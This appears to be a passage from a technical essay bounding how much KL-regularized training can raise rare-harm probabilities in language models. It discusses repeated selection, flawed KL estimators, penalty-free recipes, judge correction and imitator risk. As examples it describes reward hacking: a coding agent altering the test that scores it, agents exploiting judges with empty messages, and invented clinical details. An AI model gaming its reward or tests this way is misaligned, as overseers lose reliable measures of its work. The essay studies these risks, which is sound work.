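When a system makes many selections in a row, their density-ratio caps multiply. If each of 100 selections makes no output more than exp(0.1), or about 1.1, times likelier, the caps allow a sequence of outputs to become exp(10), or about 22,000, times likelier. But a one-in-a-million harm can become at most about 12 times likelier, as long as each selection tilts by its own bounded objective. Repeated rounds of training are worse, because the tilts add up in full if each round starts from the previous round's model.

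### Caps multiply and KL divergences add

Take an agent that works through a long task. It chooses an output x_1, its surroundings respond, it chooses x_2, and so on. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of each step given everything before it. The surroundings respond in the same way whichever distribution made the choice, so their probabilities cancel in the density ratio:

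log(Q(sequence)/P(sequence)) = L_1 + L_2 + … + L_n

Here L_i is the log density ratio of the i-th choice, given the history. If each step i is a tilt whose range divided by temperature is s_i, then L_i is at most s_i, and the cap for the sequence is exp(s_1 + … + s_n). The KL divergence of the sequence is the average of L_1 + … + L_n under Q, so it equals the sum of the average KL divergences of the steps.

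With 100 selections at s = 0.1, both rules give weak guarantees. If a harm has a one-in-a-million probability before selection, the multiplied caps allow that probability to rise to 2.2%. The KL divergences add up to at most 0.125 nats, and a KL budget of that size allows it to rise to 1.45%.

Repeated selection matters for harms that take several steps or that earlier choices make more likely, but not for harms confined to separate, unrelated answers. If a system gives a million such answers at s = 1, and the base does harm once in a million answers, the expected number of harmful answers rises from 1 to at most about 2.7.

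### Why the log ratios partly cancel

A sequence gains the full factor exp(10) only if it has the highest possible log ratio at every step. Most sequences have both positive and negative log ratios, and the average is tiny. Differential privacy researchers use this to bound the total privacy loss of many queries, and the same argument bounds harm.

Let m_i be the average of L_i under Q, given the history. It is the KL divergence of that step, so it is at most s_i²/8. L_i also lies in an interval of width s_i. By Hoeffding's lemma, for any λ above 0,

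E_Q[exp(λ(L_i − m_i)) | history] ≤ exp(λ² s_i²/8)

Let S be the sum of all the L_i − m_i, and let V = s_1² + … + s_n². Applying the lemma to the last step, then to the one before it, and so on back to the first gives E_Q[exp(λS)] ≤ exp(λ²V/8). By Markov's inequality, S then reaches a value b with probability at most exp(λ²V/8 − λb). The best choice, λ = 4b/V, gives the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality:

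Q(S ≥ b) ≤ exp(−2b²/V)

Now pick a small probability d and solve for the b that makes the right side equal to d. Except with probability d, the total log ratio is at most

e = V/8 + √(V log(1/d)/2)

Splitting the sequences into those within this limit and the rest, as Vyas and colleagues did with single outputs, gives

Q(H) ≤ exp(e) p + d

For 100 selections at s = 0.1, V is 1. With d set to one in a million, e is 0.125 + 2.63 = 2.75, and exp(e) is about 16. A harm with a baseline probability of one in a million therefore keeps a probability below 17 in a million.

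The factor depends heavily on the range of each log ratio. If we knew only that each log ratio lies between −0.1 and 0.1, an interval twice as wide, the same method would give a factor of about 316. Durfee and Rogers proved the version for intervals of width s, but with a looser limit of s²/2 on the average log ratio, which gives a factor of 23 for s = 0.1. Dong and colleagues replaced that limit with the exact maximum KL divergence of a tilt, which lowers the factor to 16.

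The additive d can go too. Harrison and Manurangsi prove that the Rényi divergence of order *a* for a single tilt is at most *a* times the tilt's maximum KL divergence, and so at most a s²/8. These limits add over the steps, so the sequence has D_a ≤ aV/8, the same as for a Gaussian tilt with σ = T√V/2. Putting this into the Rényi bound on harm and choosing the best order gives

Q(H) ≤ exp(−(√log(1/p) − √(V/8))²)

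as long as V/8 is below log(1/p). The table applies all three bounds to a one-in-a-million harm and selections at s = 0.1:

| Number of selections | Multiplied caps | exp(e) p + d, with d one in a million | Rényi bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 in a million | 3.3 in a million | 2.3 in a million |
| 100 | 2.2% | 17 in a million | 12 in a million |
| 1,000 | No limit | 1.4% | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | No limit | No limit | 97% |

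A larger d would bring the 1.4% down to about 0.2%.

The probability of harm can come close to the Rényi bound. Suppose each of 100 steps is a choice between two options that are equally likely under the base, the objective favours one of them with s = 0.1, and harm follows if the favoured option is chosen at least 74 times. The probability of harm is about 0.8 in a million under the base and about 8.6 in a million after selection, which is about 10 times as high.

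A single selection at s = 10 has the same multiplied cap as these 100 small ones, exp(10), but the single selection can actually reach it. Its V is 100 instead of 1. It has only one log ratio, so there are no others to cancel it, and the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to the full 2.2%.

These bounds hold even when each objective depends on what happened in earlier steps, as it will in most long tasks, provided that the s_i are fixed. Dong and colleagues show that the worst case is higher when each tilt is chosen after seeing the earlier outcomes than when all the tilts are chosen in advance, even with only two selections. Differentially private procedures in general have no such gap. The gap arises here because the worst tilt at each step depends on the total log ratio so far, which determines how rare the top-scoring outputs should be. They can compute the exact worst case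 for tilts chosen in advance in a number of operations proportional to n², but the exact formula for the adaptive case is too slow to compute even for fairly short sequences.

### Optimizing the total reward of a long task

All of this assumes that each step is tilted by its own reward. Optimizing the total reward over a task is different. If the KL penalty covers the whole sequence, the optimum is a single tilt:

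Q*(sequence) ∝ P(sequence) exp((r_1 + … + r_n)/T)

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) defines the KL penalty as the average log density ratio of a whole trajectory, with a single weight. Over n steps, the range of the total reward can be n times the range of one step's reward. In that case, a task of 100 steps with s = 0.1 each counts as one selection at s = 10.

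To see where the extra selection pressure goes, split the optimum into steps. At history h, the optimal agent tilts its next choice x by

r(x) + W(h, x), where W = T log E_P[exp(future reward/T)]

The average in W is over what the base would do after x, so an early choice is tilted by its own reward plus the value of everything that follows. The range of that sum can be nearly as large as the range of the whole task's reward.

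Suppose a coding agent has a one-in-a-million chance, under the base, of starting a task by altering the test that scores its work. If it does, each of the 100 steps scores 1, and otherwise each scores 0. At T = 10, tilting each step by its own reward raises the chance that the agent starts by altering the test to 1.1 in a million, while tilting by the total reward raises it to 2.2%.

The two kinds of optimization agree if no choice affects later rewards or the base's later behaviour. W is then the same after every choice and drops out, so tilting by the total is the same as making the 100 separate tilts, and the limit of 12 in a million applies again. The danger in a long task comes from early choices that change the rewards available later.

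### Training rounds that start from the last round's model

Now suppose a developer trains a model to the optimum for r at temperature T, makes the result the new reference, and trains again. The second round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/T) once more. After m rounds,

Q_m(x) ∝ P(x) exp(m r(x)/T)

Repeating the selection m times with the same objective gives the tilt of the original base at temperature T/m. At s = 1, a harm with a base probability of one in a million can reach at most 2.7 in a million after one round, 2.2% after ten and 55% after fourteen. The effect accumulates because every round pushes the probability of a given output in the same direction. If the objective changes between rounds, the exponent is the sum of the objectives divided by T, so a flaw in only one round's objective counts once, while a flaw shared by all of them counts in every round.

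The KL measured in each round can stay small while the model moves far from the original base. Suppose 0.04% of the base's outputs pass a pass-or-fail test, and a developer runs ten rounds at s = 1. The pass rate rises to 90%. No round moves the model more than 0.123 nats from that round's reference, and the ten readings add up to only 0.46 nats, but the final model is 6.70 nats from the original base. The two totals differ because KL divergences, which add over the steps of a sequence, do not add over rounds of training.

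If we know only that each round's model stays within 0.125 nats of the previous one, the worst case grows faster. The probability of a one-in-a-million harm can reach 1.45% after one round, 11% after two, 29% after three and 53% after four.

Developers have reasons to move the reference anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that as training continues, the KL term increasingly dominates the loss and shrinks the updates, so its method periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) either copies the model into the reference at set intervals or keeps merging a fraction of the model's parameters into it, though the merging only slows the drift.

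Whether this makes reward errors worse in practice is less clear. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that in repeated rounds of DPO, a model biased by noisy preferences carries that bias into the next round's objective, and that such errors may grow. By contrast, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resetting the reference led training to flatter regions, where small changes to the model matter less and the reward model was more accurate. Their theory assumes continuous, Gaussian actions, and they say it doesn't rule out regions that are flat but wrong. Better accuracy on typical outputs wouldn't restore a cap on harm relative to the original base model.

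Penalizing KL divergence from the original base P in every round avoids the drift, because each round's optimum is then a single tilt of P by the current objective, however many rounds came before.

### What to fix in advance

A guarantee covers a system's whole lifetime only if the base stays the same and p is the probability that the base would cause the harm at any time in that lifetime. A base that does harm once in a million independent answers will almost certainly do so within ten million. Drift over repeated rounds of training also weakens the bound for long tasks. Ten rounds at s = 0.1 raise each answer's s to 1, which raises V for a task of 100 such answers from 1 to 100. The Rényi bound on a one-in-a-million harm then rises from 12 in a million to over 95%.

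The total amount of selection also needs a limit. Older composition theorems required every step's strength to be fixed in advance. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two tools for cases where the strengths depend on earlier results. A filter stops the process before it exceeds a preset budget, and an odometer keeps a running bound on the total without a preset budget. In *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022) built filters that are as tight as the standard theorem for strengths fixed in advance, including the constants. Their odometers are slightly looser if they must hold at all times simultaneously.

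For tilts, such a filter adds up s_i²/8 and stops before the sum passes the preset total. A total of 0.125 allows 100 selections at s = 0.1, 25 at s = 0.2, one at s = 1, or any mix with the same sum, in any order and even if earlier outcomes determine the mix. At a constant s = 0.1, the Rényi bound for a one-in-a-million harm reaches 1 after about 11,000 selections and no longer limits the harm. A system with no planned end date would need to weaken its selections over time. If the i-th selection has s = 1/i, the multiplied caps grow without limit, but V never exceeds 1.65, and the probability of the harm stays below 24 in a million.

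A developer who can compute both models' probabilities can also enforce a limit directly. The developer adds up the actual log ratios after each step, and switches to the base model for all remaining steps as soon as the next selection could take the total above a threshold t. No sequence can then become more than exp(t) times as likely as under the base model, and the bound has no additive d. For 100 selections at s = 0.1, a threshold of 1.6 gives a cap of about 5, and by the Azuma–Hoeffding argument the switch happens in at most 2.3% of tasks. The running total has to cover the same period as the guarantee, because resetting it for each task lets every task add up to t again.

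## What do the bounds say about language models as they are trained?

At published penalty strengths, the exp(s) bound usually places no useful limit on a one-in-a-million harm. Many recent training recipes have no KL penalty at all, and one common way of applying the penalty wouldn't lead to the tilted optimum even if training converged. The base harm rate is also uncertain, because a model trained to imitate people can do things those people never would.

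### Published penalty settings

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) defines the temperature of the tilt as the penalty coefficient divided by the reward scale, so doubling every reward halves the temperature. Training recipes that report the coefficient, the reward scale and the measured KL divergence together are hard to find, so the calculation has to start from the coefficients.

*ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1 and a frozen reference model. The public training code open-instruct uses 0.05, according to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems where only an exact match with the right answer earns the reward. The table assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that the penalty measures divergence from the trusted base.

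| Coefficient T | s | exp(s) | Most harm from a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 490 million | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^434 | No limit |

With this reward range, T has to be at least 0.072 to keep the worst case at or below 50%, and at least 0.43 to keep it within ten times the base rate.

The true s may be even higher. Several of these recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* also divides each score difference by the group's standard deviation. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward range. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, the range becomes 4.1. With that baseline's coefficient of 0.04,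 s would be about 100 on such a prompt instead of 25.

Measured KL values don't give a better limit when answers are long. Training logs often report nats per token, but the bound depends on the total for the whole answer. *SAFE* (Maity, 2026) reports one run in which the estimate was 0.12 nats per token when the reward was 0.70. A hundred steps later, the estimate was 2.89 and the reward had fallen to 0.41. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.12 nats per token is 12 nats, and a KL budget of that size allows the probability of a harm to rise from one in a million to 89%. These figures are rough. Maity's estimates are sometimes negative, which a true KL divergence can't be, and some of the preprint's summary statistics conflict.

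For pass-or-fail tasks, the exact tilt has a second cap on how much likelier it can make any answer. This cap is one divided by the base's pass rate, whatever the temperature. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), the base model Qwen3-1.7B solved 69% of GSM8K problems and 10% of problems from AIME, a harder mathematics contest. On a problem that the base solves 10% of the time, the exact tilt makes no answer more than ten times likelier, even at T = 0.001.

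This cap can be weaker on some problems than the average pass rate suggests. *AGPO* (2026) reports that a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 11% of AIME 2025 problems on one attempt and 57% within 256 attempts. On most of the remaining 43%, the pass rate is probably below 1%, so the cap would be over 100.

At such low temperatures, this second cap also requires an extremely accurate optimizer. Suppose the base passes a test half the time, and one base answer in a million passes but is harmful. At T = 0.001, the exact tilt produces the harmful answer about twice in a million. A model that always passes but gives the harmful answer 10% of the time falls short of the optimum by only 0.001, the same as losing 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, the average accuracy of GRPO runs with and without the penalty differed by 0.6 points.

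### A penalty that pulls towards a different optimum

Training aims at the tilted optimum only if it follows the gradient of the penalized objective. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the traditional method subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss that the optimizer differentiates. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that nearly every GRPO implementation estimates the KL penalty correctly on average but gets its average gradient wrong.

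For an output x sampled from Q, the estimator is

k(x) = P(x)/Q(x) − 1 + log(Q(x)/P(x))

The average of P(x)/Q(x) under Q is 1, so the first two terms cancel and the average of k(x) is KL(Q‖P). But the training code differentiates k(x) for outputs already sampled, so the gradient leaves out the effect of changing Q on which outputs are sampled. The derivative for each sampled output is (1 − P(x)/Q(x)) times the gradient of log Q(x). The gradient of log Q(x) averages to zero under Q because probabilities sum to 1. The average derivative is therefore minus the average of that gradient under P, which is the gradient of KL(P‖Q).

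The penalty therefore acts on the divergence in the opposite direction. For a single choice, setting the derivative of E_Q[r] − T KL(P‖Q) to zero gives

Q(x)/P(x) = T/(λ − r(x))

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the objective scores 1 on harm and 0 on everything else, the harm probability q satisfies (q − p)/(q(1 − q)) = s. For a one-in-a-million harm:

| s | Harm under the exact tilt | Harm with the penalty on KL(P‖Q) |
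|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 0.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 in a million | 50% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 90% |

Below s = 1, this optimum still has a density-ratio cap of 1/(1 − s). Above s = 1, the harm probability is at least 1 − 1/s however rare the harm is under the base. The exp(s) guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a model trained this way, even if the optimizer does its job perfectly. (Language models choose one token at a time and often take several updates on the same samples, so the table shows the effect in its simplest form.)

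*What Broke & Why* concludes that a penalty applied this way barely regularizes, and recommends putting the plain log ratio in the reward instead, which gives the correct gradient. It cites experiments in which this change worked much better on tasks outside the training domain. Another remedy keeps the penalty in the loss but weights each sample by how its probability has changed since sampling.

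Clipping the log ratio also changes the optimum. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study a penalty that clips each log ratio to the range [−τ, τ]. This reduces the noise from rare samples but introduces an error that they find doesn't vanish with more data. Their bounds concern average reward, and the effect on rare harm can be much larger.

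When the objective rewards only harm, with s = 5 and τ = 5, a harmful output's reward exactly cancels its clipped penalty once its log ratio is above 5. Making that output even likelier adds no net penalty. It also makes the harmless outputs less likely, and their negative log ratios reduce the total penalty. The clipped objective is then −T(1 − q) log(1 − q), which is highest when the harmful output's probability q is 63%. This is the overall optimum for any single harmful output with a base probability below about 0.3%. The exact tilt would raise a harmful output with a one-in-a-million base probability to only 0.015%.

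### Training without a penalty

Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty, and that it is also disappearing from recipes for tool-using agents. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, calls removing the penalty common practice and reports that doing so caused neither over-optimization nor unstable training.

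The measured gains from removing the penalty are small. In *AGPO*, a coefficient of 0 gave 77.2% on a mathematics benchmark and 11.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 76.3% and 10.0% at a coefficient of 0.001, but performance without the penalty declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, average accuracy under GRPO was 54.0% without the penalty and 53.4% with it.

Some developers still find that the penalty helps:

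- *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.
- In *APO* (2025), a model trained without the penalty learned faster at first but later got worse, and it scored lower on general benchmarks throughout.
- *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains models to write database queries. Without a penalty, the entropy of the model's choices, a measure of their variety, fell from 0.40 to 0.10 in 40 steps and accuracy stopped improving early. The recipe now starts with a coefficient of 0.005, lowers it to 0.001 at step 40 and removes it at step 80.

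*Scaling Up RL* offers one explanation for the disagreement. It notes that the case for removing the penalty often applies to models that haven't yet had any supervised fine-tuning, and it keeps the penalty for models that have. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), the penalty preserved a model's calibration and factual accuracy but limited gains in reasoning, because it heavily discourages tokens to which the reference model assigns low probability. Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made collapses less severe in an agent that works in a computer terminal, but it also lowered the reward, and the final recipe has no penalty.

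These comparisons concern accuracy and stability, and none tests whether the penalty limits rare harm. Lambert argues that developers need the penalty less when a program checks the answers, because such rewards are much harder to over-optimize than learned reward models. When another model judges the answers, small penalties may not prevent reward hacking, meaning high scores without real quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a weaker judge with penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting.

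Without the KL penalty (T = 0), the objective is the average score alone, so every distribution over the top-scoring outputs is optimal. That includes one that always gives the same harmful answer, as long as that answer passes the test. With any positive T, the exact optimum keeps the passing answers in the same proportions to each other as in the base model. A recipe that lowers the penalty coefficient to zero partway through training also ends up with the T = 0 objective.

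Newer methods often limit how far the model moves from the version that generated the latest training samples. Lambert describes several that ignore tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling. These methods keep long agent runs stable, but they don't limit the total distance from the base model, for the same reason that small KL readings in successive training rounds don't.

A model trained without a KL penalty can still stay fairly close to the base model. Lambert summarizes work showing that, among the models that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones with a low KL divergence from the original model. In that work, the divergence on the new task's data predicted very accurately how much of its earlier skills the model forgot. But the researchers measured KL(P‖Q), and a value of 0.01 nats in that direction allows a harm probability of about 1%.

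Developers could measure how close a trained model comes to the tilt. They would score a large pool of base answers, reweight the pool until its KL divergence matches the trained model's, and compare the two average rewards. The tilt has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence, so the gap measures how far the trained model falls short. Best-of-n would be a useful second comparison, because its reward per nat is close to the best possible when scores are ranks. The pool has to be large, because reweighting 8,192 answers can't produce a divergence above log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. A trained model's divergence can exceed that on long answers even at 0.02 nats per token.

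### Why labels from the base miss rare errors

If temperature and the optimizer don't limit harm, developers can try to correct the objective before training on it. Dandapanthula and colleagues show that the usual method, labeling samples from the base model, can fail when the judge's errors are rare.

Their simplest model has one good output and K bad ones, which together have a base probability of ε. The judge wrongly scores each bad output γ higher than the good one. Tilting by this judge multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(γ/T). With ε = 1%, γ = 1 and T = 0.2, the odds rise 148-fold, and bad outputs make up 60% of samples after tilting. The judge still looks accurate on base samples, because 99% of them are the good output.

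Suppose 100 outputs are bad, each with a base probability of one in 10,000, and a label corrects the judge only on the output that was labelled. Labelling a thousand base samples reaches about 10 of the 100 bad outputs, and tilting by the corrected judge still produces bad outputs 57% of the time. Finding all 100 takes about 52,000 base samples on average, compared with about 520 if the samples were drawn uniformly from the bad outputs. More generally, Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that labelling base samples takes about 1/ε times as many samples as the best possible method.

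Their remedy, envelope sampling, draws the outputs to label from a different distribution. It weights each output by the highest probability the trained model could give it under any plausible correction to the judge, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A plausible correction changes the differences between scores by at most S points and has limited variance. For a very rare output, this highest probability is about exp(S/T) times its probability under the model trained against the uncorrected judge, and exp(S/T) is the density-ratio cap for a tilt by the correction.

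The cap also explains why this helps. Let h be the true reward, r the corrected judge and ρ the distribution from which the labels come. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

shortfall ≤ (1/(2T)) × C × Var_ρ(h − r)

The shortfall is the loss under the true reward from training on r instead of h. It equals T times the KL divergence between the tilts by r and h, which depends on the variance of h − r under the tilts on the path from r to h. Labels drawn from ρ measure the variance under ρ instead. The variance under any tilt on the path is at most C times that, where C is the largest density ratio of any of these tilts to ρ. Of all labelling distributions, the envelope has the smallest worst-case C.

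The team draws from the envelope by sampling answers from the model trained on the uncorrected judge and accepting rarer answers with higher probability. This requires the probability of each sampled answer but no extra training.

#### Clinical notes

The clinical-note experiment described earlier also tested envelope sampling. Qwen3-4B wrote the notes and Qwen3-8B scored them. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol revised the rubric using eight labelled notes, which came either from the base model or from the envelope. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the labels and judged the final notes. The table shows the results after 128 DPO updates, averaged over three random seeds.

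| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Rubric revised with base samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Rubric revised with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Completeness scores rose with both revised rubrics. The average difference in quality between them was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). The frequency of such notes rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, which multiplies their odds by 15. An exact tilt could do this only if s were at least 2.7.

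#### Agreement with a user's wrong answer

The trivia test described earlier removes the uncertainty about training by computing the tilt exactly. The test uses Qwen3.8-27B and 58 questions with two possible answers each. A label replaces the judge's score for one answer with the truth. Without labels, the error rate after tilting is 37.7%.

After 256 labels on samples from the base model, the error rate is still above 33%, because 97% of the samples are correct answers, which the judge doesn't overrate. Half of the envelope's samples are wrong answers, and after 256 labels on those samples the error rate is 2.1%. Labeling all 116 answers takes about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model.

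The errors in these experiments had base rates of a few percent, far above one in a million. With S/T = 5, the envelope raises the probability of an output by a factor of at most 148. If the judge-trained model gave a harmful answer once in a million times, it would take at least 20,000 labelled answers from the envelope to have a 95% chance of finding one. The method also assumes that the judge is close enough to the truth, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say people typically can't verify. Their theory treats the trained model as an exact tilt.

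### Tempering the base

Wang and colleagues change the base as well as the reward. Their tempered and tilted distribution is

Q(x) ∝ P(x)^α exp(r(x)/T)

With α = 1, this is the ordinary tilt. A larger α concentrates the base on its likeliest outputs, and α = 0 removes the base's influence. Wang and colleagues choose α and 1/T by maximizing the true reward on a small calibration set. If the reward used in the tilt is usually wrong on that set, 1/T can become negative.

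One experiment tested this on multiple-choice science questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images and gets 63.4% right on its own. The model was paired with an artificial reward that chose the right answer at an adjustable rate. After calibration on 200 questions, the combination generally did at least as well as either the model or the reward alone. When the reward was right less than 40% of the time, the calibrated system gained accuracy by moving away from the answers the reward favoured.

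The same method can combine several language models, using each one's probabilities as a reward. On GSM8K, combining four small models raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B from 43.7% to 60.1%, compared with 59.4% for the strongest best-of-n baseline. For Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, the method reached 83.9%, less than the 84.5% from best-of-n.

Tempering can weaken the guarantee for rare harm, because the exp(s) cap now applies relative to the tempered base, where a harm may be much more common than in P. Suppose one harmful output has a base probability of one in a million, and a billion harmless outputs have a base probability of about one in a billion each. At α = 2, with no reward, the harmful output's probability rises to 0.1%. In the science experiment, the calibrated α was close to zero when the reward was accurate, so the base gave almost no protection. In the mathematics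 experiment, Wang and colleagues sampled by soft best-of-n with at most 200 candidates, so no output could become more than 200 times as likely as under the model that generated the candidates.

### When the base imitates trusted people

The guarantees depend on the base model's harm rate, but people usually trust a base model because it imitates human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an imitator can give a noticeable probability to things the people it imitates would never do.

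Training an imitator keeps the divergence from the people to the model small. This doesn't ensure that the divergence from the selected model to the people is small, which a limit on harm relative to the people would require. Suppose that people never perform a certain action and the imitator performs it 1% of the time. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only about 0.01 nats. If selection leaves the imitator unchanged, the divergence from the selected model to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the selected model to the people is infinite.

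#### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. A hypothesis that takes n bits to write as a program starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, and the imitator updates the weights as it observes people.

For each hypothesis there is a second one that agrees with it until some event E that has never happened before, and from then on chooses whatever earns a high reward. The second program is Δ bits longer, enough to describe the reward, the event and the target reward level, and to carry out a search. Because the two hypotheses agree until E happens, no earlier data can favour the first over the second.

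After E, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its probability, so a policy that adopts this behaviour has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator. (The theorem as printed divides Δ by log 2, which gives a looser limit.) The limit doesn't depend on how long the policy goes on, and it depends on how much data the imitator saw only through the complexity of E. More data makes new events harder to describe, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

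If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator's probability of switching would be about one in a million even if people never behaved that way. A search for high reward would probably take much more code. At 200 bits, the behaviour would require a KL divergence of 139 nats, which a penalty of 0.01 nats per token would allow across 14,000 tokens. A density-ratio cap is much stricter. If no output can become more than 22,026 times likelier, a behaviour that starts at 2⁻²⁰⁰ stays below 10⁻⁵⁵. The theorem is therefore a greater concern for large KL budgets than for caps. Some unwanted behaviour is much simpler than a search, though, so the imitator may give it a far higher probability.

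#### The experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without fine-tuning, which continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained an agent to play the teacher, starting from the same model. The reward was how positive each student reply was, scored from 0 to 1 by another model. When they used a weak fixed KL penalty, the agent ignored it after finding a high-reward strategy, and when they used a strong one, the agent never learned. So they built a network that can't exceed a given KL budget, and allowed 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

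The agents learned to send empty teacher messages, which tend to produce empty student replies that earn a neutral 0.5. They used much of their KL budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing used little of the budget. With 20 nats, the agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were at least as frequent.

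GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event certain if its base probability is one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as one in 22,026 real teaching conversations consist of a teacher repeatedly saying nothing, so they think the imitator gives this behaviour too high a probability. They add that the agent found a simple behaviour, but not through the planning described in the theorem, so the experiment supports only part of the argument.

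One of their four runs with a 10-nat budget earned much less reward than the others, and they discarded it as insufficiently optimized. Models trained under the same budget can therefore fall short of the best attainable reward by very different amounts.

#### An imitator that asks for help

Their alternative is a cautious imitator. It keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 90% and 10%, the imitator takes the first action 70% of the time, takes the second 10% of the time, and asks for help the other 20%.

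With high probability, the set contains the true description of people's behaviour. When it does, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than people do, so a KL budget relative to the imitator also holds relative to people. A density-ratio cap carries over in the same way, so an action that people never take still has a probability of zero.

The probability that the imitator asks for help tends to zero, since the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum over unlimited time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models could be used in place of the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group may leave out a hypothesis that matters.

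### Estimating a very low base harm rate

Sampling from the base measures its harm rate directly, including any harm that imitation has added, but the estimate is imprecise when harm is rare. If three million samples contain three harmful outputs, the estimate is one in a million, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 in a million. If reviewers miss half of the harmful outputs, the true rate is about twice the estimate. Under an exact tilt, an error in p changes the limit on harm by the same factor, whereas the worst case in a KL ball hardly changes.

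Importance sampling needs fewer samples than drawing from the base model P. One can train or prompt a second model G to produce the harm often, draw outputs from G, and average P(x)/G(x) over all the draws, counting zero for each harmless output. The expected result is the base probability of all the harmful outputs that G can produce. If G produces harm 1% of the time, 10,000 draws contain about 100 harmful outputs. The standard error would then be about 10% of the estimate if P(x)/G(x) were the same for every harmful output. For a one-in-a-million harm, getting 100 harmful outputs from the base would take about 100 million draws.

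But the estimate is usually too low if G rarely produces some kinds of harm that the base can produce. Suppose half of the base's harm is of a kind that G produces once in a billion draws. Nearly every set of 10,000 draws will then give an estimate near half the true rate, with a small standard error and no sign of a problem. By Markov's inequality, the estimate exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. This gives a lower limit on p, but a harm guarantee needs an upper limit. Without assumptions about G, importance sampling can therefore show that a base model is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough.

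The results of both methods also depend on which prompts are used. The rate could average one in a million over the test prompts and still be 10% on one prompt in 100,000. Users may send that kind of prompt more often than the testers did, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns situations that no earlier data covered.
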